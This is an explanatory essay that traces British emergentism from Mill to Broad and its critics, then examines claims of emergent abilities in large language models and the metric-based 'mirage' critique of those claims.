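# British emergentism and the idea of emergent abilities in AI

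## What Mill, Lewes, Alexander and Lloyd Morgan meant by emergence

British emergentism is a line of thought in philosophy, running from J. S. Mill in 1843 to C. D. Broad in 1925, which holds that some wholes have properties that nobody could work out from their parts. Its usual example was water, but its main concern was life and mind. Since 2022, AI researchers have used the same word, "emergent", for abilities that large language models show and smaller ones lack. A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which token, a word or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. The calculation depends on stored numbers called parameters, of which a modern model has billions. These are set during training, when the program repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and an automatic procedure keeps adjusting the parameters slightly to make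 the correct token more probable. Because the emergentists wrote before any of this existed, what they meant has to be worked out from their own examples.

Those examples were part of a debate about living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* places the emergentists between the mechanists and the vitalists. Mechanists held that physics and chemistry govern the whole of life. Vitalists believed that a directing principle, the "entelechy", also steered the growth of an embryo or the regrowth of a lost part. The emergentists rejected any such extra ingredient, but they also denied that a living body is only the sum of its chemistry.

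### Mill's two modes of joint causation

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, the sixth chapter of Book III of his *System of Logic* (1843), J. S. Mill argued that if we know what each of two causes does alone, we can often say what they will do together. One of his examples is a body pushed north by one force and east by another. If the first force alone would carry the body 3 metres in a given time, and the second alone 4 metres (the numbers are not Mill's), then together they carry it to a point 3 metres north and 4 metres east of its start, which is 5 metres away in a straight line. The body would have reached the same point if the forces had acted one after the other. Mill used the name Composition of Causes for the principle that applies whenever a joint effect is identical with the sum of the separate effects. The sum can involve subtraction, as when a drain empties a reservoir as fast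 as a stream fills it. The water level stays the same, but both causes have still had their full effect.

Mill argued that the properties of a chemical compound are not the sum of the properties of its components. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the taste of acetic acid added to the taste of lead. Mill used this to explain why mechanics is a deductive science and chemistry is not. A student of mechanics can calculate the effect of a combination that nobody has tried, but a chemist has to try it. He thought living bodies were an even stronger example. The tongue consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar products, but nobody could work out from knowledge of those substances that a tongue can taste.

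Mill called the laws that appear in these cases "heteropathic". His chapter does not contain the matching word "homopathic", for laws and effects that obey the Composition of Causes, though both the Stanford encyclopedia and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* credit him with it.

Mill thought that every object obeys the Composition of Causes in some respects and that heteropathic cases are the exception, so he did not divide things into additive and non-additive kinds. For example, a compound or an animal weighs exactly as much as its elements together. Four chapters later in *A System of Logic*, he argued that the only reason to think hydrogen and oxygen are still present in water is that their weights add up. If weight had changed as the other properties do, chemists would have seen one substance turn into another and would probably never have arrived at the idea of composition.

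Increasing a cause can also change the kind of effect it has. Mill's example is heat. A certain quantity makes a body expand, twice that quantity melts it, and three times that quantity decomposes it. These effects have no common measure, so it makes no sense to ask whether the effect has grown in proportion to the heat. In Mill's view, proportionality fails exactly where the Composition of Causes fails.

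### Resultants and emergents

The word "emergent" came a generation later, in the passage "Resultants and Emergents" of George Henry Lewes's *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875). Lewes called an effect a resultant when it is the sum or difference of what its causes would do separately. A resultant can be traced back to its causes because they are of one kind and share a unit. An emergent arises when unlike things work together. Heat added to heat gives a measurable amount of heat, but when heat is added to various substances, one expands, another liquefies and another crystallises. Gold is unchanged by hydrochloric acid or nitric acid alone, but a mixture of the two turns it into a chloride.

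So far this is Mill's contrast under new names, but Lewes also had a second idea, which summaries tend to omit. He introduced the emergent as an effect in which "we cannot always trace the steps of the process", which describes a limit on our knowledge. He wrote that if agent A has the value x and agent B the value y, their resultant must be x + y, provided that nothing else interferes. Something else nearly always does, and nobody ever knows all the factors exactly, so he concluded that every real effect is strictly speaking an emergent and that pure resultants exist only in idealised constructions. The Internet encyclopedia describes emergent effects as qualitatively novel, which fits the gold and the water but omits this second idea.

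The word then went more or less unused until the biologist C. Lloyd Morgan revived it. Information Philosopher reproduces a short history by the philosopher Brian McLaughlin, in which Samuel Alexander says that he took "emergent" from Lloyd Morgan, who had reminded him that it was Lewes's. Early in *Emergent Evolution* (1923), in the Gifford Archives' *Lecture I. Emergence*, Lloyd Morgan gives the example of carbon combining with sulphur to form carbon bisulphide. He gave no figures, but the compound has two sulphur atoms for each carbon atom, so by atomic weight 12 grams of carbon combine with 64 grams of sulphur to make 76 grams of the compound. That total is a resultant, because anyone who knew the proportions could have predicted it before the compound was ever made. Carbon and sulphur are both solids at room temperature, but carbon bisulphide is a colourless liquid that boils at about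 46 °C and catches fire very easily. These emergent properties are not sums of the properties of the two solids, and on Lloyd Morgan's account they could be discovered only by making the compound and observing it.

Ten years earlier, in *Spencer's Philosophy of Science*, C. Lloyd Morgan (1913) had made the same distinction using the terms "additive" and "constitutive", and had explained where the new properties come from. The formula H₂O lists two atoms of hydrogen and one of oxygen, but it does not specify how the three atoms are related. Morgan thought this specific relation was what distinguished the molecule, and "relatedness" became his technical term for it.

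### Alexander's levels and natural piety

Samuel Alexander (1920) built a picture of the whole world on emergence in *The Order of Qualities*, part of his *Space, Time, and Deity*. The lowest level is space-time, which contains only motions. Certain groupings of motions are matter, certain groupings of material processes are alive, and certain groupings of living processes have minds. He put colour and the other sensible qualities between bare matter and life, and deity above mind. Each step up has the same form. When processes of one level, *a*, fall into a particular arrangement, which Alexander called a constellation, the arrangement has a new quality B and behaves in a new way, *ab*. The *ab*-processes are still *a*-processes, but not merely *a*-processes.

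Alexander held that nothing explains why a particular arrangement has a particular quality. The investigator notes the fact and accepts it with "natural piety", Alexander's gentler phrase for what others would call submitting to brute fact.

This is hard to reconcile with Alexander's other main claim, that the new quality is "expressible without residue" in terms of the level below. He wrote that a living body's behaviour is entirely physical and chemical, and that someone who knew the constellation could describe it all in those terms. He used this point against Hans Driesch, the biologist who had revived the idea of the entelechy. Driesch's striking evidence was that a single cell separated from a very young embryo may still grow into a normal but smaller animal. Alexander replied that one should look to the plan of the original arrangement before inventing an entelechy to direct it.

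An example from later in Alexander's book, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps show how the two claims fit together. Alexander imagined a calculator of unlimited power, like the one the mathematician Laplace described, who knows the basic laws of physics and the state of the universe before life began. He allowed that this calculator might predict where every piece of matter would later go, but not the qualities of life and mind. The encyclopedia concludes that his view is close to present-day non-reductive physicalism, which holds that everything is physical but the higher sciences have their own concepts and laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him as describing levels of explanation, which it classifies as a weak form of emergence.

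Weak emergence here means that a property follows from the parts, but only by working through or simulating the process. Strong emergence means that it does not follow even in theory. Alexander is near the weak end about the motions of matter, but not about the qualities, which no amount of simulation would let us derive. Readers who class him as a weak emergentist have to play down his idea of natural piety.

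### Lloyd Morgan on prediction and continuity

Lewes had said that we learn of emergents only by experience. Lloyd Morgan himself raised the objection that this does not set emergents apart, since we learn of everything by experience, including the fact that weights add.

Lloyd Morgan imagines three successive levels of events, A, B and C. B contains a kind of relation that A lacks, and C contains a kind that neither A nor B has. Someone whose whole experience lay on level B could not predict the emergent characters of level C, because those characters express relations that do not yet exist. Someone confined to level A could not predict those of B for the same reason. Further study of the lower level would not help in either case, because the new kind of relation is not present there.

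This argument is weaker than it seems, because people can sometimes work out a relation they have never met. Engineers, for example, calculate how a bridge of a new design will carry its load before anyone builds one. Lloyd Morgan partly conceded this. He wrote that full knowledge of physics and chemistry would fail to reveal life only if life really is emergent and not a very complicated sum, and he called its emergence a hypothesis. The unpredictability therefore follows from the hypothesis and cannot also be evidence for it.

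He also readily conceded that once you have seen what emerges in one case, you can predict it in similar cases, such as a second flask of carbon bisulphide. He denied that you could predict it before seeing the first.

Lloyd Morgan held that emergence leaves no gap in the course of events. He called an emergent step a "critical turning-point" and accepted that it may look like a jump, but he thought that emergents never occur without resultants, which continue unbroken underneath. Resultants can, however, occur without emergents. The Gifford Archives lecture illustrates his view with the atomic physics of the early 1920s. Each chemical element seems to differ from the one before it by a single added electron, yet the elements fall into families with shared characteristics. He suggested that this family character may be emergent.

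In Lloyd Morgan's view, higher levels affect lower ones. Mind requires life and life requires matter, not the reverse, but physical events in a living body run differently than they would without life. Vitalists would have agreed and attributed the difference to a vital force. Lloyd Morgan rejected this explanation because nobody treats other new levels that way. If life needs a special agency, he asked, why not have one for crystals, and others for molecules and atoms? He believed that God was the ultimate explanation of the whole scheme, but he considered this a matter for philosophy and ruled out divine intervention at particular steps.

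### Where the four differ

The four differ first over additivity. Mill and Lewes use it to define their contrast, and Lloyd Morgan even defines a mechanical explanation as one that deals only with effects that can be calculated by adding and subtracting. His definition is too narrow. A push that brings a resting body of mass m to speed v gives it energy ½mv². Two such pushes in the same direction bring it to speed 2v and give it energy 2mv², twice the sum of what each push would give alone. The energy is not additive, but anyone who knows the formula can predict it. (The example is not theirs, and Mill could fairly reply that the motions, at least, still add.) Alexander avoids the difficulty because his mark of emergence is a new quality in a new arrangement, whether or not the effects are additive.

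They disagree more sharply about unpredictability. Mill said that chemists cannot foresee a new compound "in the present state of our knowledge", and he expected this to improve. He thought that the actions of a compound would never be the sum of the actions of its elements, but that a fixed rule might connect the two and enough study of other compounds might reveal it. He already had partial examples, such as the rule that two dissolved salts exchange partners whenever the exchange produces something insoluble, which lets a chemist predict what a new pair will do. He held that the basic laws of life could not be derived from the laws of the ingredients alone, though the particular facts of life, however complex, might all follow from comparatively simple laws of life. Lewes went further and treated the label "emergent" itself as provisional. He said that a mathematical formula may some day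 express how the gases become water, and that until then we must regard water as an emergent. Lloyd Morgan's argument from levels offers no such prospect, and Alexander offers it for the motions but not for the qualities. Mill expected progress to come from studying other compounds. Lloyd Morgan's lecture leaves open how much a predictor may learn from them, and Broad made that part of his definition of emergence in 1925.

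Alexander and Lloyd Morgan were concerned with novelty in the history of nature. Mill and Lewes did not require an emergent property to be new to the world. Water is as good an example as any for them, even though chemists can make it repeatedly. For Alexander, new qualities come into existence in time, and for Lloyd Morgan, emergence is a feature of evolution from the "fire-mist" onwards. The physicist John Tyndall had said that the human mind was once latent in a fiery cloud. Lloyd Morgan replied that it is hard to see how the relations inside a crystal could exist before there were any crystals, and that in true evolution there is "more in the conclusion than is given in the premises". Mill had used the same figure of speech to opposite effect, to describe the limits of inference rather than the development of the world. He argued that no one could deduce taste from gelatine, because a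 conclusion never contains an elementary fact missing from its premises.

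## C. D. Broad's test for emergence and the objections to it

The earlier emergentists said that nobody could predict certain properties, but they did not specify how much the predictor was allowed to know. C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher who had worked in a chemical laboratory during the First World War, specified this in the second chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925).

### Between the entelechy and the machine

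One possible explanation Broad considered for why some things behave so differently from others is that they contain a special component. Silver chloride, for example, differs from common salt because it contains silver where salt contains sodium. The vitalists explained life in the same way, by saying that living bodies contain an entelechy and dead ones do not. Broad called this view Substantial Vitalism and thought it possible but unsatisfactory. Chemists know what a group of atoms such as CH₃ consists of, and they can move it from one compound to another and watch the properties change, but nobody can revive a corpse by moving an entelechy into it from a living man. Broad did not reject entelechies merely because nobody had isolated one, since chemists had believed in some elements before isolating them, and groups such as CH₃ could not exist alone either.

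The other possible answer is that the difference lies in how the parts are arranged. On the mechanistic version of this answer, someone who knew enough about how the parts behave elsewhere could deduce how the whole behaves, while on the emergent version nobody could. Broad suspected that many people had accepted entelechies only because they had overlooked the emergent version.

Broad defined emergence for a whole made of constituents A, B and C in a relation R, which he wrote R(A, B, C). All wholes with the same kinds of constituents in the same kind of relation have certain characteristic properties, and A, B and C can also occur in wholes where the relation is different. The properties are emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C "in isolation or in other wholes" that are not of the form R(A, B, C). A mechanist accepts all of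 this except the claim that the deduction is impossible.

The phrase "in other wholes" makes it hard for a property to count as emergent. Someone trying to deduce the properties of water may study every other compound of hydrogen and of oxygen, and may use any general law found along the way. Water's properties are emergent only if they still can't be deduced. Emergence in this sense is compatible with strict determinism. Broad accepted that silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride, in that the same elements combined in the same way always give the same result.

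### Why every prediction needs other wholes

Broad let the reasoner study other wholes because he thought nobody ever predicts how a whole will behave from its separate parts alone. A prediction needs two pieces of information, neither of which follows from the other: how each part behaves separately, and the law of composition, which gives the behaviour of the whole from that of the parts.

If one tap alone delivers 3 litres a minute into a tank and another alone delivers 4 (the numbers are not Broad's), the two together do not necessarily deliver 7. If both taps draw on the same pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open. If one runs hot and the other cold, the water changes volume as it mixes, even though each tap still delivers as much as it did alone.

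The same goes for two forces acting on a particle at an angle. Experiment shows that the particle's motion is the vector sum of the motions each force would have produced alone, and studying either force by itself would not reveal this rule. Broad added, following Bertrand Russell, that a vector sum is not literally a sum, since a velocity of 5 miles an hour does not contain velocities of 3 and 4 as parts. Mill's model case of addition is therefore only a fairly simple mathematical function, which reduces to ordinary addition when the forces lie along one line. So Broad's definition of emergence does not depend on additivity. Kinetic energy does not add, but it does not count as emergent under his definition, because we can learn its formula from other moving bodies.

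Broad argued that whenever people seem to predict a whole from its parts alone, they are also assuming that it will obey a law of composition they have seen other wholes obey. The assumption is so familiar that they do not notice it. In mechanics it is safe, since the same simple law has held for wholes of very different kinds.

Broad thought chemistry had no known law connecting the properties of every compound with those of its elements. Even if mechanism were correct, studying silver alone and chlorine alone would not reveal the properties of silver chloride. The important point for Broad was that studying other compounds would not reveal them either. Chemists also knew of no pair of laws, one for all silver compounds and one for all chlorine compounds, that they could combine to predict those properties. So far as anyone knew, the law for silver chloride was unique. Chemists could discover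 it only from samples of silver chloride and could apply it only to further samples.

By contrast, someone who has never seen a clock can work out exactly what it will do from a description of its construction and a knowledge of how springs and rigid bodies behave in other things. This behavior is unique to clocks, but it follows from laws that also apply elsewhere.

### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

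Broad did not want something to count as emergent just because a physicist could not do the mathematics needed to deduce it or could not see atoms. He therefore proposed replacing Ernest Rutherford, the leading atomic physicist of the day, with a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. He called mathematical difficulty a trivial qualification because his question was logical. Whether a conclusion follows from premises does not depend on whether anyone can derive it.

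If mechanism is true of chemistry, Broad's archangel could deduce, without observing a sample, which elements combine, in what proportions, and how the compounds react. If compounds are emergent, the archangel could not predict silver chloride any better than we can. Weak emergence does not count as emergence by Broad's test, because the archangel could carry out any simulation.

Broad then asked whether there would be anything the archangel could not deduce even if chemistry were entirely mechanistic. He considered a typical textbook description of ammonia: nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through a mixture of them, and the resulting gas has three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, dissolves readily in water, and has a pungent smell. The archangel could deduce all of this except the smell. It could predict the changes that ammonia would cause in the lining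 of the nose and in the olfactory nerves, but it could not know that a smell would accompany those changes, or what the smell would be like, without smelling ammonia or hearing about it from someone who had.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charlie Dunbar Broad* treats this as a version of the knowledge argument against physicalism: if someone could know every physical fact and still not know everything, some facts are not physical. According to the article, the argument does not establish emergentism by itself, since a dualist who believes in separate minds could also accept it. Broad needed further arguments against dualism, which he gave later in the book.

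Ernest Nagel thought that arguments of this type proved very little. In *Malicious Philosophies* (1943) he pointed out that no statement containing a term can be deduced from statements that do not contain it. For example, we cannot deduce that water is transparent from premises that never mention transparency, but only because of how deduction works. His point applies to the smell of ammonia, because the archangel's premises mention only particles and their motions. Broad could accept it and reply that this is why a separate law has to connect the motions with the smell. But the point does not apply to breathing. Breathing is a movement, and the premises already describe movements, so a missing term would not explain a failure to deduce it.

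Broad was much less sure about breathing than about smells. He admitted that apparent emergence in physical behaviour may always be due to our imperfect knowledge of microscopic structure or our weakness in mathematics. Since people can predict the movements of some complex wholes, such as clocks, nobody can prove that the movements of breathing are emergent. He likewise offered silver chloride as the most plausible example, not a proven one.

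### Trans-ordinal laws and three classes of property

If there are emergent properties, the sciences form a hierarchy, whose levels Broad called "orders". Things of one order consist of things of the order below, but they also have properties that no lower thing has and that no one could deduce using any law of composition found at lower levels. A trans-ordinal law connects these new properties with the parts and structure from which they arise, while an intra-ordinal law connects properties within a single order.

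Broad used living bodies to illustrate this, supposing that they form an order. The power to reproduce might be an ultimate characteristic, meaning that all living bodies have it, nothing simpler does, and nobody could deduce it from lower levels. The law that anything made of certain chemicals in a certain arrangement can reproduce would then be trans-ordinal. Much of what happens when a heart beats might be only a reducible characteristic. Hearts beat only in living things, but the archangel could deduce the beating from the structure of the body and from laws that also apply to non-living matter. A property can therefore first appear at a higher level without being emergent. Mass is an ordinally neutral property, since living bodies share it with everything at lower levels.

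Broad saw nothing mysterious in a trans-ordinal law. Once scientists have discovered one, they can use it to predict and control things, as they would any other law. It is peculiar only in that they have to wait for an actual instance before they can discover it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats unpredictability as a consequence of emergence, not as what emergence consists in. Broad was also less reverent than Alexander about brute facts, and called natural piety the "philosophic jam" that helps people swallow them.

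### Pepper's dilemma

In 1926 the American philosopher Stephen Pepper argued that a supposedly emergent property is either not new or has no effects. Jeffrey Goldstein's *Emergence Then and Now* (2004), which introduces a reprint of Pepper's article, sets out the argument in terms of variables. Suppose that the quantities q, r, s and t describe the lower level, and somebody claims that a new quantity, a, has emerged. If a is a function of the old quantities, for example a = q × r, then any law that mentions a can be rewritten with q × r in its place, so a is just another lower-level quantity. If a is not a function of them, Pepper concluded that it would be an epiphenomenon, a by-product without effects. He also considered whether only the relation among the old quantities might be new, and replied that this would be a modification of relations that already existed.

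Goldstein objects that Pepper assumes from the start that rearrangement cannot produce anything new. Paul Meehl and Wilfrid Sellars had given a more exact reply in 1956, arguing that removing a symbol from an equation does not show that the thing it stands for belongs to the lower level. Suppose that s = t everywhere outside living bodies, but that inside them s = t + qr. Whether or not we write the second law with a separate symbol for the emergent property, nobody could deduce it from the first, and no study of non-living things would reveal the extra term, which is all that a trans-ordinal law requires. Pepper showed that emergent properties depend on the lower level in a lawful way, as Broad had already said, but not that anyone could deduce the law of that dependence from other laws.

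This reply works less well for smells. Maxime Hilbert and Olivier Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, see Pepper's dilemma as a forerunner of the best-known modern objection to emergence, Jaegwon Kim's causal exclusion argument. Kim argued that if physical causes are enough to produce every physical effect, an emergent property has no effects left to cause. In the made-up case, ordinary physical causes are not enough, because the extra term changes what happens. But in the ammonia example, the archangel can predict everything that happens in the nerves without knowing about the smell, so the smell seems to have no effects. Pepper's objection is therefore strongest against Broad's most convincing example of emergence. Broad admitted that nobody could prove the examples that could escape it, such as breathing.

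### Are the laws of motion any different?

Another objection is that Broad drew an arbitrary line between mechanics and chemistry. Hilbert and Sartenaer endorse this objection and associate it with critics such as Charles Baylis (1929). In their account, Broad thought we can deduce the paths of colliding billiard balls a priori from the laws of motion, while we can know the laws of chemistry only from experience. But we also learn the laws of motion from experience, so it is unclear why only chemical reactions should count as emergent.

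This misreads Broad, who said that we discover by experiment how forces combine. For him the difference was how widely a law applies once we have discovered it. Laws learned from pendulums and springs also apply to a clock that nobody has built yet, while the law for silver chloride applies only to silver chloride. Hilbert and Sartenaer also cite the smell of ammonia as an example of Broad's view of chemistry, although he used it to show what would remain unpredictable even if all of chemistry were mechanistic.

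A better version of the objection is that Broad's test depends on which wholes count as "other wholes", and he gave no general rule for deciding. If a large crystal of silver chloride counts as a different kind of whole from a small one, a chemist can learn most of the large crystal's properties by studying small ones, so those properties are not emergent. Broad would answer that the two crystals are of the same kind because they have the same elements in the same structure. That is reasonable in chemistry, which has an established way of classifying structures, but it is less clear how to apply the test in fields without one.

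### Emergence relative to a theory

In 1948 the philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed to make this dependence explicit. They argued that we can ask whether a property is emergent only after specifying three things. The first is what counts as a part. The volume of a brick wall may be the sum of the volumes of its bricks but not of its molecules. The second is which properties of the parts we may use. If the properties of hydrogen include "forms a transparent liquid when combined with oxygen", the transparency of water follows at once, and if we always allow such properties, nothing is emergent. The third is which theory we have. A property is emergent relative to these three choices if the theory does not let us deduce it from the permitted facts about the parts. On this view, emergence reflects what we know at a given time, so a property can stop being emergent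 when our theories improve.

Hempel and Oppenheim cited Dmitri Mendeleev's successful prediction of germanium against Broad's claim that only samples of silver chloride could reveal its properties. In 1871 Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict the undiscovered element and properties of several of its compounds. Chemists discovered germanium in 1886. Mendeleev had expected its chloride to be a liquid boiling a little below 100 °C, and the chloride boils at about 86 °C.

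Broad allowed for some successes of this sort. He noted that compounds containing a certain group of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen atoms are acidic, and that replacing chlorine with bromine or iodine might change a compound's properties in a regular way. He insisted only that chemists have to find such laws by comparing actual compounds, and that the laws are not special cases of one general law. Still, the boiling point of germanium chloride was not emergent by his own test, because Mendeleev estimated it from other wholes. Broad went too far when he said that studying other compounds was useless.

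The example does not show that emergence is always relative to a theory, however. Broad's test concerns what could be deduced from complete knowledge of the parts in other wholes, and a new theory cannot change that. It can only show that we were wrong to call something emergent, which Broad accepted could happen. He also addressed which properties of the parts to include. We can say that silver has a hidden property of forming silver chloride with chlorine, or that we know all of silver's properties but lack the law by which they combine with chlorine's. Broad thought the choice made no practical difference, because either way we have to bring the two elements together to find out what they form. His test excludes the trivial deduction that worried Hempel and Oppenheim because it allows only knowledge of the parts in other wholes.

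They also argued that even deriving the weight of a water molecule requires a law, since the claim that weights add is empirical and, according to relativity, only approximately true. They concluded that emergentists had no good reason to treat weight differently from other properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we can learn the law for weight by studying any other whole, so weight is not emergent by Broad's definition. It adds that even an emergent property can in a sense be explained by its trans-ordinal law. The law itself has no explanation, but every account of the world leaves some laws unexplained.

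### Why the movement declined

Broad's book was the last major work of British emergentism, and historians disagree about why. Brian McLaughlin, whose 1992 essay is the standard history, found no "philosophical mistakes" in the doctrine and attributed its fall to advances in science, above all quantum mechanics. The timing fits his explanation, since quantum mechanics took shape in 1925 and 1926, and in 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to calculate how two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. The same equations apply to the electrons and nuclei in any compound, so physicists now had the kind of general law that Broad had said chemistry lacked.

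Hilbert and Sartenaer reply that nobody at the time seems to have seen quantum mechanics as a threat to emergentism. The entomologist W. M. Wheeler listed quantum theory in 1926 among the developments that supported emergence. Niels Bohr wrote in 1933 that biology must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that cannot be explained. Even Herbert Feigl, who opposed emergentism, regarded the reduction of biology to quantum physics as a speculative guess in 1958. Hilbert and Sartenaer blame philosophical critics for emergentism's decline, especially the logical empiricists, who wanted a unified science and distrusted any doctrine that some facts are inexplicable. They note that emergentism revived in the 1960s and 1970s, just as logical empiricism was declining. Their paper has apparently not yet appeared in a journal, but PhilSci-Archive, an online repository for the philosophy of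 science, lists it as a preprint, in a version deposited on 25 March 2025.

Hilbert and Sartenaer have the better evidence about why philosophers lost interest in emergence, though some of it comes from scientists who already liked the idea. One of the criticisms they endorse misreads Broad, but a bad argument can still damage a movement. McLaughlin is right, however, that quantum mechanics undermined the emergentists' favourite examples. Silver chloride is no longer a good candidate for a compound with a law of its own. Quantum mechanics does not affect the example of ammonia's smell, because Broad's archangel already had a complete mechanistic chemistry and still could not deduce the smell.

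## How language models came to have "emergent abilities", and the mirage critique

AI researchers took the word "emergent" from physics, not from Broad. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the rest of science. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes his claim that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Fifty years after Anderson's essay, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied the idea to AI. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase in scale, and reserved "phase transition" for the sudden ones.

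In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues adapt their general definition from Steinhardt's and trace it back to Anderson. They also cite work on emergence in materials physics, computer science and economics, and one philosophical collection, Corradini and O'Connor's *Emergence in Science and Philosophy* (2010). They do not cite Mill, Lewes, Alexander, Lloyd Morgan or Broad. Berti and colleagues credit Lewes with the word, but they quote him on stages of evolution, not on his contrast between resultants and emergents.

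### The 2022 survey

For language models, Wei and colleagues proposed a narrower definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They wrote that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. They measured scale by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and by its number of parameters.

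Most of their evidence came from results others had already published. They plotted each model's score on a task against its scale and looked for tasks on which scores stayed close to chance up to some point and then rose well above chance. Many of the tasks used few-shot prompting, in which the researcher puts a few solved examples and a new problem into the model's input, without training the model further.

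For three-digit addition and subtraction, for example, Wei and colleagues put the threshold in OpenAI's GPT-3 family at about 2 × 10²² training operations, which corresponds to the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters on a similar arithmetic test. Berti and colleagues report that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The threshold is therefore the point where the score starts to rise, and a model just past it still gets most sums wrong.

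Another case was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the model's design or training and suggested building a model that could use the text on both sides of a word. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any such change, at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. GPT-3's flat results had been a poor guide to how a larger model would do, and the redesign was not needed to beat chance.

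Wei and colleagues thought the thresholds could change. On 14 of the more than 200 tests in BIG-Bench, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, but the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

They also warned that a test that accepts only exactly correct answers can make steady improvement look sudden. When they examined six emergent BIG-Bench tasks with a finer measure, they found that models were improving even at small sizes where the usual score was flat. They still doubted that scoring explained everything, because sudden improvements also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long, exactly correct answers, and because the finer measure did not help them predict the scale at which a score would rise sharply.

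### Why steady progress can look like a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this warning into a general argument. The argument begins with loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0 when p is 1, and about 0.69 when p is one half.

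Average loss falls smoothly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues write it as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Setting this equal to −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, gives p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N increases.

Suppose that the answer to a problem is L tokens long and that a grader gives credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. A more lenient grader might count the wrong tokens instead, and would expect to find L(1 − p) of them. With L = 5, and with values of p chosen here for illustration, the two graders would report the following:

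| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to the strict score, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42, even though each increase reduces the average number of wrong tokens by exactly one.

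A small test and a shortage of large models can also make the rise look more abrupt. A model with p = 0.3 would get about one answer in 400 exactly right, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem to lack the ability. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. A steep but continuous rise anywhere in the 26-fold gap between the last two would look like a jump.

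Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, since the answer is a single choice. The scoring is all or nothing, so on a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no credit to full credit. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. If all five tokens were always right or wrong together, the strict score would equal p and rise no faster than accuracy on single tokens. The more errors cluster this way, the less of a jump p^L can explain.

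The argument also assumes that p rises smoothly on the task in question. Researchers have shown that the average loss over an enormous body of text falls smoothly, but the digits of sums are a tiny part of that text, so the average could fall smoothly even if a model learned to add suddenly. The derivation therefore shows that steady progress could have produced the published curves, but experiments are needed to determine whether it did.

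### How the mirage argument did in tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first asked the four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored the answers by exact match, accuracy on the longer ones jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved much more steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected from p^L.

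Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong, but it is off by 7,000. Anyone who needs the sum should prefer exact match, but edit distance can still reveal whether models were improving before they could get whole answers right, which was the point at issue. They also note that the plot with extra questions has a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. They are right that the rise is large, and the extra questions show only that it began above zero.

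For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at which metrics produced emergent abilities in BIG-Bench. They reasoned that real emergent abilities should appear under any reasonable metric. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence on an automatic score. Berti and colleagues think the cut-off for this score was too strict, since a series of results such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall far below it. However, a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand showed the same pattern. It included only 4 metrics, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics.

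Rescoring individual tasks is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grade, rescored them with the Brier score, and found that the jumps disappeared. But they showed this for only three tasks, and Berti and colleagues argue that one of the three had no jump originally.

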